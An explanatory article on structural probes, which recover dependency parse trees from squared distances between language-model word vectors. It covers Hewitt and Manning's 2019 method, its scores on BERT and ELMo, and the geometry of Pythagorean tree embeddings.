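# Structural probes: syntactic trees as distances between word vectors in language models

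## Parse trees, word vectors and probes

Structural probes are tools for finding the grammar of a sentence inside a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. For every word of a sentence, the network computes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Linguists describe the same sentence as a tree, in which links join the words that belong together. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) proposed looking for the tree by learning a linear map under which the squared distance between two words' vectors approximates the number of links separating them in the tree. They tested this method on ELMo and BERT, two popular language models at the time.

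### Dependency trees

Grammarians draw sentences as trees in two main ways. A phrase-structure tree, or constituency tree, groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, so "the dog" has its own node. In a dependency tree, the only nodes are the words, and each link joins a head, the central organising word, to a dependent, which modifies or completes the head.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give three conditions for a dependency structure to be a tree in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. One word, the root, has no head, every other word has exactly one head, and exactly one path leads from the root to each word.

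Take the sentence "The dog chased cats yesterday". The verb is the root. Its subject "dog", its object "cats" and the time word "yesterday" all attach to it, and "The" attaches to "dog":

```
chased
├── dog
│   └── The
├── cats
└── yesterday
```

Links usually have a label for the grammatical relation, such as subject, object or determiner. Universal Dependencies, an open project that annotates sentences in more than 100 languages, has 37 such labels. It includes almost 200 treebanks, which are collections of parsed sentences. Probing studies take the trees they treat as correct from treebanks.

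The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The path from "dog" to "cats" goes through "chased", so the distance is 2. The tree depth of a word is the number of links between it and the root. The depth is 0 for "chased", 1 for "dog", "cats" and "yesterday", and 2 for "The".

Depth and distance have a simple connection, which runs through the lowest common ancestor. A word's ancestors are the words on its path up to the root, and it helps to count the word itself among them. The lowest common ancestor of two words is then the deepest word that is an ancestor of both. For "The" and "cats" it is "chased"; for "The" and "dog" it is "dog". The path between any two words *i* and *j* climbs from *i* to their lowest common ancestor *a* and then descends to *j*. The climb takes depth(*i*) − depth(*a*) steps and the descent takes depth(*j*) − depth(*a*), which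 gives

distance(*i*, *j*) = depth(*i*) + depth(*j*) − 2 × depth(*a*).

This gives 2 + 1 − 0 = 3 for "The" and "cats", and 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 for "The" and "dog". The tree distances for the sentence's ten word pairs are below, with the word-order distance (how many positions apart the two words are) for comparison.

| Pair | Lowest common ancestor | Tree distance | Word-order distance |
|---|---|---|---|
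| The, dog | dog | 1 | 1 |
| The, chased | chased | 2 | 2 |
| The, cats | chased | 3 | 3 |
| The, yesterday | chased | 3 | 4 |
| dog, chased | chased | 1 | 1 |
| dog, cats | chased | 2 | 2 |
| dog, yesterday | chased | 2 | 3 |
| chased, cats | chased | 1 | 1 |
| chased, yesterday | chased | 1 | 2 |
| cats, yesterday | chased | 2 | 1 |

The two distances agree for six pairs out of ten. In a short English sentence, much of the tree follows the order of the words, and anyone who claims to have found syntax in a model has to account for this.

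In longer sentences, words that are far apart in word order can be close in the parse tree. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied the 2019 paper, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is right next to "was" and "chef" is six positions away, but the chef is the one out of food, and the post's tree puts "chef" and "was" one link apart. Keeping track of this would help a model predict what comes next. Agreement works the same way. If the subject is "chefs", the verb becomes "were", whatever nouns come in between. Hewitt and Manning point out that tree distance accounts for this, because the verb is closer in the tree to its subject than to the intervening nouns.

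The table of distances also contains the whole tree, apart from the direction and labels of the links. In the example, the pairs at distance 1 are the four links. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) states that, in general, tables of tree distances and undirected trees match one to one. Even the ranking of the pairs from nearest to farthest is enough to recover the tree, because the minimum spanning tree (the set of links that joins all the words at the smallest total distance) depends only on that ranking.

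Distances alone don't determine which of two linked words depends on the other. If "dog" were the root and "chased" its dependent, all ten distances would stay the same. The direction can be read from the words' depths, because the deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

### From word types to contextual embeddings

A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, and a word token is one occurrence of it in a text. "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens but four types, because "the" occurs twice. The word-vector methods that became standard in the mid-2010s, such as word2vec and GloVe, give each type one vector, so "dog" has the same vector in every sentence.

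Vectors of this sort cannot encode a parse tree, because a word has the same vector in every sentence. In the running example, "dog" and "cats" are 2 links apart in the tree. In "The dog of the woman who likes cats slept", they are 3 links apart, by way of "woman" and "likes". The distance between their vectors is the same in both sentences, and any map applied to the vectors would also give the same distance for both.

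Contextual models take in a whole sentence and compute a vector for each token, layer by layer. The lowest layer gives each word a vector that ignores its neighbours. Each later layer computes a new vector for each token from the vectors of the layer below, including those of other tokens. ELMo does this with recurrent networks that read the sentence word by word, one from the left and one from the right. BERT, like most language models since, is a transformer. Each of its layers first uses a mechanism called attention to mix information from other tokens into each token's vector, then processes each position separately.

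A contextual embedding is a model's vector for a word at a given layer, and it depends on the rest of the sentence. The larger of the two BERT models that researchers usually probe has 24 layers, so it produces 24 contextual embeddings, each of 1,024 numbers, for a single occurrence of "dog". The choice of layer matters, and probing studies commonly report results for each layer. In models of the GPT family, which process text from left to right, the vector of "dog" can depend on "The" but not on "chased". Any information about the link between subject and verb must therefore be in the vectors of the verb or later words.

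Language models split text into subword pieces, or tokens, each with its own vector. A long or rare word may therefore have several vectors, but it has only one node in a treebank. Hewitt and Manning gave each word the average of its pieces' vectors and remarked that this makes their scores a lower bound on what BERT can do. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses this averaging, at every layer.

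### What a probe is

The 1,024 numbers in a word vector aren't labeled with what they represent. A probe is a small supervised model that learns to predict a property from another model's internal vectors. Researchers train probes to find out whether the vectors encode that property.

Probing studies follow much the same procedure. Researchers start with sentences in which people have marked the property, such as the part of speech of every word. They run the language model on these sentences with its weights frozen and store each word's vector at some layer. They then train a small classifier to predict the property from the vector alone, and test it on sentences it did not see in training. If the classifier does well, the vectors contained the information in a form that it could extract.

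In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies of static word vectors. Work on translation networks followed in 2016. Researchers turned to probes because the vectors were hard to interpret. A network's success at a practical task such as answering questions reveals little about what it encodes, since many kinds of knowledge could produce that success, whereas a probe tests for one simple property at a time.

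A good probe score does not by itself show that a model has learned a piece of grammar. A probe tests whether the model encodes that grammar in a way the probe can extract, which Stanford NLP calls a proxy question. Belinkov asks what to make of a score of 87.8. Such a score means little without something to compare it with, because a probe can recover a good deal even from the vectors of networks with random weights.

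Many researchers prefer linear probes, which can only weight the numbers in a vector and add them up, because a more powerful probe might learn the task by itself. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the language model uses the information the probe found. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks kinds of evidence about a property inside a network on a six-level scale and puts a successful probe near the bottom.

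### Features of single words, and a fact about pairs

Why should a linear probe work at all? The usual explanation is that a model represents each property as a direction in its vector space. A feature, in this sense, is a property of a single token that corresponds to such a direction, and the token's vector is the sum of the directions of all its features, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present:

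*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + *f*₃*w*₃ + …

Here *h* is the vector, the *w*'s are directions and the *f*'s are strengths. In the running example, the vector for "dog" might combine directions for "noun", "singular" and "animal". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite the best-known evidence for this picture, which comes from static word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". A model can also represent more features than its vectors have dimensions, but the directions then overlap somewhat. This is called superposition.

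The picture of features as directions has weaknesses. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define a feature satisfactorily and worked with a provisional definition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Most researchers still start from this picture, and it suits properties like "noun" very well, because "dog" is a noun by itself.

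A parse tree describes relations between words. That "dog" depends on "chased" is a fact about the pair, not a property of either word. A feature of single words, such as "is a subject", is enough to match a subject to its verb when the sentence has only one verb. But "The dog that cats fear chased mice" has two subjects and two verbs, and the feature doesn't determine which subject goes with which verb. The number of pairs also grows quickly with sentence length, from 10 in a sentence of 5 words to 190 in a sentence of 20, while the model still has only one vector per word at each layer. It is therefore not obvious how these vectors could encode a tree.

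One opening is that points in a space do have something that belongs to pairs, namely the distance between them. Trees have distances too.

Up to 2019, researchers had mostly probed for less than a whole parse tree. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, trained linear probes on language models of three different architectures and got between 97.2 and 97.4% of part-of-speech tags right. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, probed single links between words. Their probe received the vectors of a word and its head, such as "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun", and had to name the relation, here nominal subject. Contextual vectors did much better on such syntactic tasks than vectors without context. But the probe was given the linked words and only had to label the link, so the experiment could not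 show whether the vectors reveal which words are linked.

Hewitt and Manning wrote that existing methods did not test whether models represent whole syntax trees, which is a little too strong because Peters and colleagues had come close to doing so. They represented every possible stretch of words by the vectors of its first and last words and the product and difference of those vectors. A linear classifier then predicted what kind of phrase, if any, each stretch was, and a further step resolved conflicts between overlapping phrases to build a valid constituency tree. Trees built from language-model vectors scored nearly 80 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and invented phrases. The same procedure on GloVe vectors scored 18.1.

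So a good deal of the tree was recoverable. Hewitt and Manning objected that the experiment's probe was rather complex and left it unclear how the vectors encode the tree. The classifier judged each span of words separately, and the tree was assembled only afterwards. Nobody had yet tested whether a single geometry, the same for all sentences, encodes the tree distance between every pair of words.

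## The structural probe and the 2019 result

Hewitt and Manning looked for syntactic trees in the distances between word vectors, using a single matrix, B. Their probe multiplies each word's contextual embedding *h* by B, then predicts the tree distance between two words as the squared straight-line distance between the resulting vectors. They trained B on a treebank and used the same B for every sentence.

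### The distance formula

For two words *i* and *j* with embeddings *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ, the squared distance is

‖B(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² = (B(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))ᵀ (B(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)).

The formula multiplies the difference between the two embeddings by B and adds up the squares of the resulting numbers. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and multiplying that row by the original column gives the sum of the squares.) If an embedding has *m* numbers, B has *m* columns and *k* rows, so B*h* has *k* numbers. The researcher chooses *k*.

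Suppose a model had embeddings of only three numbers, with (2, 1, 5) for "dog" and (1, 1, 9) for "chased". The difference is (1, 0, −4), and its squared length is 1 + 0 + 16 = 17, far from the tree distance of 1. If B keeps the first two numbers of any vector and drops the third, the difference becomes (1, 0), with squared length 1. The third number might hold something unrelated to the tree, such as the topic of the text. Hewitt and Manning expected real embeddings to be like this, because a model has to encode many kinds of information and is unlikely to use the whole vector for syntax. With a real B, each number in B*h* is a weighted sum of all the numbers in *h*, not just a copy of one of them.

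The same squared distance has a second form. With A = BᵀB, it equals

(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)ᵀ A (*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ).

Here the embeddings stay fixed, and A changes how distances between them are measured. A defines an inner product, a rule that assigns a number to any two vectors and determines lengths and distances. The ordinary dot product is the case where A has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the toy example, the diagonal is 1, 1, 0. Many matrices B give the same A, because rotating the probe space changes the entries of B but none of the distances. The individual axes of the probe space therefore have no meaning of their own.

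A proper distance, or metric, is zero only between a point and itself. The probe's distance can also be zero between different embeddings. It is 0 between (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −3), for example, because B drops the only number in which they differ. Such pairs exist whenever B has fewer rows than columns. A B with 64 rows and 1,024 columns ignores at least 960 dimensions of the embedding space. Mathematicians call a distance with this one defect a pseudometric. The defect is useful in a probe because sentences with different meanings can have the same tree. For "The dog chased cats yesterday" and "The boy wrote poems yesterday", one B has to produce the same ten distances. That is easier if B can ignore directions that encode what the words mean.

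Squaring also breaks the rule that going directly between two points is never longer than going through a third. Points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have squared distances of 1 between neighbours and 4 between the ends, so the direct route (4) is longer than the route through the middle point (1 + 1 = 2). Hewitt and Manning fitted the squared distance anyway because it consistently worked better than the plain one. They left the reason as an open question and suggested that it might have to do with the gradients of the loss. Taking square roots afterwards gives back an ordinary distance (apart from the blind directions) and doesn't change the ranking of the pairs, so the tree is the same either way.

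### Training the probe

The training procedure looks for the B that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ over sentences *s* of (1/|*s*|²) × Σ over *i*, *j* of | distance(*i*, *j*) − ‖B(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |

Here |*s*| is the number of words in the sentence and distance(*i*, *j*) is the tree distance from the treebank. The upright bars around the difference take its absolute value, so a prediction 0.3 too high counts as much as one 0.3 too low. Stanford NLP's blog post omits these bars, which must be a mistake, because the loss would then fall without limit as the predicted distances grew.

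A sentence of |*s*| words has |*s*|² pairs, counting each pair in both orders and each word paired with itself, at distance 0. Dividing the inner sum by |*s*|² gives the average error per pair. Without this division, a 20-word sentence would weigh 16 times as much as a 5-word one. The loss includes every pair, even words at opposite ends of the sentence that have no grammatical relation to each other.

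Hewitt and Manning minimised the loss by gradient descent, changing the entries of B in small steps. Each step used 20 sentences, and training went through the data at most 40 times. They cut the step size to a tenth whenever the loss on a separate development set failed to reach a new low. They trained a separate B for each layer of the language model.

### The depth probe

Since distances leave open which of two linked words is the head, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to predict tree depth. This one works with the length of a single vector: the squared length of B*h*ᵢ should equal the depth of word *i*. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) writes out the loss for one sentence as

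(1/|*s*|) × Σ over *i* of | depth(*i*) − ‖B*h*ᵢ‖² |.

In "The dog chased cats yesterday", a perfect depth probe would map "chased" to a vector of squared length 0, "dog", "cats" and "yesterday" to vectors of squared length 1, and "The" to a vector of squared length 2. The word with the shortest vector is the predicted root.

The distance probe and the depth probe have separate matrices, and their predictions need not agree. Hewitt and Manning scored them separately. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) instead combined the two to derive a tree with a root and directed links, so the tree could be scored with the standard parsing metric that also checks direction.

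### From distances to a tree

For a new sentence, the distance probe gives one number per pair of words, and these numbers are hardly ever whole. The minimum spanning tree turns them into a parse. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, built it with Kruskal's algorithm, which goes through the pairs from nearest to farthest and links each pair unless a path already joins the two words. Suppose a probe predicted these distances for the running example:

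| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| dog, chased | 1 | 0.9 |
| chased, cats | 1 | 1.1 |
| The, dog | 1 | 1.2 |
| chased, yesterday | 1 | 1.4 |
| cats, yesterday | 2 | 1.7 |
| dog, cats | 2 | 1.9 |
| The, chased | 2 | 2.3 |
| dog, yesterday | 2 | 2.4 |
| The, cats | 3 | 2.8 |
| The, yesterday | 3 | 3.4 |

Every predicted distance is wrong, by 0.25 on average. But the algorithm links the first four pairs, which connects all five words, and those four links form the true tree.

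If the prediction for "cats" and "yesterday" were 1.3 instead of 1.7, this pair would move up to fourth place, ahead of "chased" and "yesterday". The algorithm would then attach "yesterday" to the wrong word, "cats", and skip the pair "chased" and "yesterday" because a path through "cats" would already join them.

That change raised the average error only from 0.25 to 0.29. If the prediction for "The" and "yesterday" had been 5.0 instead, the average error would have risen to 0.41, but the tree would still have been correct. In general, the tree is correct if the predicted distance for each unlinked pair is greater than the predicted distance for every link on the path between the two words. Errors on words two links apart, like "cats" and "yesterday", easily break this condition, while errors on distant pairs seldom do.

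### Two scores

The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of true links that the predicted tree contains, ignoring direction and type. The first set of predictions scores 100, and the second, which gets three of the four links right, scores 75. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) specify in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* that links are counted over all the sentences together, so every link has the same weight and long sentences count for more. Hewitt and Manning left out punctuation marks, as is usual in parsing.

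The other score, the distance Spearman, is the rank correlation between a word's true and predicted distances to the other words in its sentence. It is 1 if both sets of distances put the other words in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Hewitt and Manning averaged the correlations over sentences of the same length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words. They chose this range to leave out very simple sentences and lengths that are rare in the test data.

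In the running example, the distance Spearman (taken over each word's four neighbours in the list) is 0.90 for the predictions in the table, although the tree is perfect. The score is below 1 because some of the true distances are tied. "Dog" and "yesterday" are both two links from "cats", but the predictions are 1.9 and 1.7, so they get different ranks. A probe almost never predicts exactly equal distances, so in practice the score cannot reach 1 when there are ties. With the faulty value for "cats" and "yesterday", the score drops to 0.84.

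UUAS depends only on which words the predicted tree links. The distance Spearman covers every pair of words but depends only on how the distances rank. Neither score measures whether the probe predicts a distance of 3 as 3, and Hewitt and Manning note that none of their results would change if they took the square root of every prediction.

### The Penn Treebank experiment

Hewitt and Manning ran the procedure on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of parsed English. Its standard parsing portion consists of *Wall Street Journal* articles annotated with phrase-structure trees. A set of rules converts these to dependency trees. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that the usual split has 39,831 sentences for training, 1,700 for development and 2,416 for testing. Neither ELMo nor BERT was trained on parse trees.

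To interpret the scores, Hewitt and Manning needed baselines with some useful information but no ability to parse:

- The word-order chain links every word to the next one.
- ELMo's layer 0 gives each word a vector built from its spelling, with no context and no position.
- The decaying average replaces each of these vectors with a weighted average of all the layer-0 vectors in the sentence. The weight halves with each position of word-order distance.
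- The random BiLSTM passes the layer-0 vectors through a recurrent network that reads in both directions, like ELMo's, but has random weights.

| Vectors | UUAS | Distance Spearman | Root found (%) | Depth Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-order chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Decaying average | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random BiLSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
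| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The depth Spearman compares the true and predicted order of the words by depth, in the same way as the distance Spearman.

The chain's 48.9 means nearly half of the links in this treebank join neighbouring words, so a probe's score is weak evidence about syntax unless it is well above 50. ELMo's layer 0 scores far below the chain because its vector for each word is the same whatever the word order. It still finds the root in 54.3% of sentences, probably because the root is usually a verb and a word's spelling is a good clue to its part of speech.

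Hewitt and Manning argue from the baselines that their probe can't simply learn to parse on top of any informative vectors. ELMo's layer 0 is weak evidence for this, since no probe could rebuild a tree from vectors without word order. The random BiLSTM is a fairer test because it has the same capacity as ELMo's layer 1 but is untrained. Its trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. Training on text raises the score from 59.8 to 77.0, and BERT-large reaches 82.5. Hewitt and Manning developed the hypothesis while analysing recurrent models like ELMo and applied it to BERT without modification, so they are less likely to have tailored the method to the model on which it did best.

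By Vigneaux and colleagues' count, the test set has 47,332 links between words, or almost 20 per sentence. With a score of 82.5, the best probe gets three or four of those wrong in an average sentence. Hewitt and Manning wrote that their results are evidence that "entire syntax trees" are implicit in the models' vector geometry, but they did not report how many trees the probe recovered without an error. The scores are evidence only of an approximate tree, with most of the links right and the ranking of distances largely preserved.

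The blog post illustrates the probe's errors with four sentences in which more and more plural nouns separate a singular subject from its verb. It shows the distances that the probe predicts from layer 16 of BERT-large. The subject and verb stay close together however many nouns intervene, but some of the other links are plainly wrong, including one between "the" and a verb. The post presents this as a suggestion and leaves the full study to future work. The test also differs from asking a model to choose the right verb form, because BERT was given the correct form. The distances looked largely the same when BERT was given a sentence with the wrong verb form, so the probe may be finding more than a match in number between noun and verb.

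These figures are from 2019, for models that were new then. In 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues reran the 2019 code on five models of up to 6 billion parameters, and BERT-base still scored highest.

### Rank and layers

In the main experiment B was square, which for BERT-large means more than a million learned numbers. Hewitt and Manning then reduced the number of rows *k*, which limits the rank of B, the number of dimensions the probe space uses. The share of correct links rose with *k* up to 64 or 128 and then stopped rising. At *k* = 64, B has 65,536 numbers and the probe space has a sixteenth as many dimensions as BERT-large's embedding space.

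So a small part of the space is enough to recover the links as well as this method can. ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large all needed about the same rank, though BERT-base has 768 dimensions and the other two have 1,024. Hewitt and Manning noted this "with curiosity" but offered no explanation. Chen, Fu and colleagues (*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, 2021) found the same plateau near 64 for BERT-base and conjectured that the model has an intrinsic syntactic subspace of about that size. The plateau could also partly reflect the measure. Hewitt and Manning plotted tree reconstruction, which stops improving once the nearest words are right, even if the longer distances fit better.

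The tree is easiest to recover from the middle of the network. ELMo did best at layer 1, the first layer with context, BERT-base at layer 7 of 12, and BERT-large at layers 15 and 16 of 24. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern for BERT-base. Vigneaux and colleagues also probed between the attention and feed-forward steps of each layer, and found that BERT-base did best right after the attention step of the eighth layer.

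### A strict hypothesis

Word vectors could "contain" a parse tree in several senses. The loosest is that someone can train a parser on them. Hewitt and Manning concede that a deep network trained on the same vectors would almost certainly find more correct links than their probe. But such a network can do much of the parsing itself.

Hewitt and Manning's reviewers proposed an intermediate approach, probing for heads. A common kind of parser scores every word in the sentence as a possible head of every other word and picks the best combination. For a 20-word sentence, such a probe has to get 20 choices right, one per word, including the choice of no head for the root. Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis covers all 190 pairs of words. They propose that one inner product, the same for every sentence, gives a squared distance between word vectors equal to the tree distance. A word's vector would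 then reflect how near the word is to every other word in the tree, as well as which word governs it. They compare this to the "king" and "queen" finding in static word vectors, because both are claims about the shape of the space. Their hypothesis also lets researchers study further questions, such as how many dimensions the tree takes up.

Hewitt and Manning also avoided heads because the correct tree is not always clear. Linguists disagree about whether the preposition or the noun heads "in the garden", whether "the" or "dog" heads "the dog", and how to treat auxiliaries like "has" in "has chased". A model that followed a different convention from the treebank's would fail a test on heads in all of these phrases. Hewitt and Manning argue that with distances, the vectors can differ from the treebank on such points and still encode roughly the same overall structure.

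That is partly true. If "The" were the head of "dog" in the running example, "The" would attach to "chased" and "dog" to "The". Six of the ten distances would change, each by one link, so their ranking would stay mostly the same. UUAS would be affected more, falling to 75 because the link between "dog" and "chased" would be gone. The training loss also uses the treebank's distances, so B learns the treebank's convention as far as the vectors allow.

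Because the hypothesis is strict, a high score is stronger evidence than it would be for a flexible probe, but a low score counts only against this particular encoding. Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that their study tests only one hypothesis, and write that future probes will make other trade-offs between the complexity of the probe and the claim it tests. Chen and colleagues made one such trade-off by replacing ordinary flat space with hyperbolic space, which is curved and has room for many more branches far from the centre, while keeping the dimension at 64. On layer 16 of BERT-large, UUAS rose from 81.7 to 85.9, while the scores for two baselines, the word-order chain and ELMo's layer 0, fell slightly. If the curved probe is no better at learning to parse, as the baselines suggest, then the 2019 numbers underestimate how much of the tree BERT encodes.

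## Why the squared distance fits a tree

Hewitt and Manning fitted the squared distance because it worked better than the plain distance, but they left open why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a geometric reason in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. The words of any tree can be placed in flat (Euclidean) space so that the squared distances between them equal the tree distances. Plain straight-line distances can equal the tree distances only if the tree is a simple chain.

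### A head with three dependents

Plain Euclidean distances between word vectors cannot always equal tree distances. In "The dog chased cats yesterday", the words "dog", "cats" and "yesterday" all depend on "chased", so each must lie at distance 1 from "chased" and at distance 2 from the other two. The distance from "dog" to "cats" then equals the length of the route through "chased", which is possible in Euclidean space only if "chased" lies on the straight line between them. "Cats" must therefore be the mirror image of "dog" on the far side of "chased". The same reasoning applies to "yesterday", so "cats" and "yesterday" would occupy the same point, although their tree distance is 2.

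The argument holds in any number of dimensions, so adding more doesn't help. Every tree that isn't a chain has a word with at least three neighbours, so chains are the only trees that plain distances can match exactly.

The proof shows only that plain distance can't fit a tree exactly, and a probe never achieves an exact fit anyway. Plain distance can still come fairly close. If the links keep length 1, the three dependents can spread out at 120 degrees around "chased", which puts each pair 1.73 apart instead of 2. With more dependents the pairs must be closer together, but in enough dimensions they can always stay more than 1.41 apart. For trees in general, the unavoidable distortion grows extremely slowly with the number of words. So the proof doesn't fully explain why the plain-distance probe did worse in 2019.

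### Right angles

Coenen and colleagues call a placement a power-*p* embedding if the straight-line distance, raised to the power *p*, equals the tree distance. The case *p* = 2 is a Pythagorean embedding, and they give a recipe for it. Put the root at the origin. Then place every other word one unit away from its head, in a direction perpendicular to all the directions used so far:

*f*(root) = 0, *f*(child) = *f*(head) + a new perpendicular unit vector.

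The running example has four links, so it needs four directions:

| Word | Head | Position |
|---|---|---|
| chased | none | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| dog | chased | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| cats | chased | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| yesterday | chased | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| The | dog | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

The difference between "The" and "cats" is (1, −1, 0, 1), with squared length 3, which is their tree distance. For "dog" and "cats" it is (1, −1, 0, 0), with squared length 2, and for "The" and "dog" it is (0, 0, 0, 1), with squared length 1. These also equal the tree distances, as do the squared lengths for the other seven pairs.

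In any tree, each link on the path between two words is a step of length 1, forwards or backwards, along a direction that belongs to that link alone. These directions are at right angles to one another. If the path has *m* links, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between the two words' vectors is *m*.

If word positions consist of zeros and ones, the squared distance between two words is the number of coordinates in which they differ. Each coordinate corresponds to one link in the tree and is 1 for the words below that link, so it could be seen as a yes-or-no feature of a word.

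Layer and Rhodes (2016), in *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings*, studied the same construction for evolutionary trees, whose links have different lengths. A link of length *w* gets a step of length √*w*, so the squared distance between two points again equals the total length of the path between them. They also proved that no three points of such an embedding form an obtuse angle. Squared distances can violate the triangle inequality, making a detour shorter than the direct route, but only when the angle at the intermediate point is obtuse. The squared distances between the words of an exactly embedded tree therefore satisfy the triangle inequality.

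In the example, "dog", "chased" and "cats" form a right-angled triangle, with "cats" at a distance of √2 from "dog". In a longer chain of words, each link is at right angles to all the others, so two words nine links apart are only three units apart in unsquared distance.

### Depth and common ancestors

The same vectors also give each word's depth. With the root at the origin, a word's vector is the sum of the steps from the root to that word, so its squared length is the number of steps, which is the word's depth. "The" is at (1, 0, 0, 1), which has squared length 2, and it is two links below "chased". The depth probe tests for this relationship.

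The inner product of two words' vectors (the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products) is the depth of the words' lowest common ancestor. Each link above both words contributes 1 and every other link contributes 0, and the links above both words are exactly those between the root and that ancestor. For "The" and "dog" the inner product is 1, because "dog" counts as its own ancestor and has depth 1. For "The" and "cats" it is 0, because their lowest common ancestor is "chased", which has depth 0.

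For any two vectors *x* and *y*, school algebra gives

‖*x* − *y*‖² = ‖*x*‖² + ‖*y*‖² − 2 *x*·*y*.

Replacing each term by its meaning in the tree turns this into

distance = depth + depth − 2 × depth of the lowest common ancestor.

So the rule that connects distance and depth in any tree is, in a Pythagorean embedding, the expansion of a square.

Layer and Rhodes proved a more general version that needs no root. For any two paths in the tree, the inner product of their displacements from start to end is the length of the stretch they share, with a minus sign if they run along it in opposite directions. The paths from "cats" to "The" and from "cats" to "yesterday" share one link, so the inner product is 1. If two paths share no link, their displacements are perpendicular. It follows from the distances alone that every edge vector (the difference between the vectors of two linked words) is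 perpendicular to every other.

In an exact embedding, one map could give both distances and depths. Shifting a tree changes none of its distances, but depth requires the root to sit at zero, so the map would have to send the root word of every sentence, whether "chased" or "slept", to the same point. Chen and colleagues trained one map on both targets, using layer 7 of BERT-base. UUAS fell from 79.8 to 73.8, and the share of roots found fell from 88.0% to 83.3%. A shared flat map thus predicts both fairly well, but an exact embedding with each root at zero would avoid these losses.

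### How many dimensions a sentence needs

The recipe uses a new dimension for every link, so *n* words take *n* − 1 dimensions. No other placement with the same distances can use fewer. Layer and Rhodes explain that a word at the end of a branch has a non-zero coordinate for its last link, where all the other words have zero, so removing the word removes exactly one dimension. Repeating this until one word is left removes *n* − 1 dimensions. Any other placement with the same distances has the same shape, so it needs as many dimensions.

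A sentence of 20 words, about the average in the Penn Treebank test set, needs 19 dimensions for an exact tree, and 64 dimensions can hold an exact tree of up to 65 words. The 2019 probe stopped improving at a rank between 64 and 128, which is enough for almost any single sentence. Different sentences can also share directions. For example, the direction that separates "dog" from "chased" in one sentence can separate "boy" from "wrote" in another.

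This may partly explain why ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large needed about the same rank despite their different sizes, since their probes had to fit the same trees. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, also found no gain beyond a rank of 64 or 128 on the English Web Treebank, another collection of parsed English. But an approximate tree needs fewer dimensions than an exact one, so it could be a coincidence that the gains stop at a rank close to the length of long sentences.

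Distances fix the shape of the embedded tree but not its position or orientation. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole arrangement gives another Pythagorean embedding of the same tree, and there are no others. The coordinates of zeros and ones come from one choice of axes among infinitely many, and there is no reason for a probe to find that one. The shape doesn't mark the root either, since starting the recipe from "dog" instead of "chased" produces the same arrangement, reflected and shifted.

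### Why the square and not another power

In the 1930s, Isaac Schoenberg found a general test for whether a table of distances could be a table of squared straight-line distances. As *Metric graphs of negative type* (2025) states it, the square root of a distance fits into Euclidean space if and only if the distance has negative type. The test gives each point a positive or negative weight so that the weights add up to zero, multiplies the distance between each two points by both their weights, and adds up the results over all pairs. The distance has negative type if this total is never above zero, whatever the weights.

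Trees pass this test. Each link splits the words into two sides. If the weights on one side add up to *S*, those on the other add up to −*S*, and the link contributes −2*S*² to the total (counting each pair in both orders). Since no link's contribution is positive, the total cannot be positive. Hjorth, Lisonek and colleagues (1998) proved in *Finite metric spaces of strictly negative type* that all finite trees pass strictly, meaning that the total is zero only when every weight is zero. Strictness is equivalent to an exact embedding of the *n* words needing *n* − 1 dimensions.

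Graphs that are not trees can fail the test. Suppose two words were each linked to the same three other words, which no dependency tree allows. With weights of 3 for the two and −2 for the three, the total is +12, so no arrangement of points in any number of dimensions has squared distances that match the path lengths in this graph. A squared-distance probe therefore suits trees but could not fit every kind of linguistic graph.

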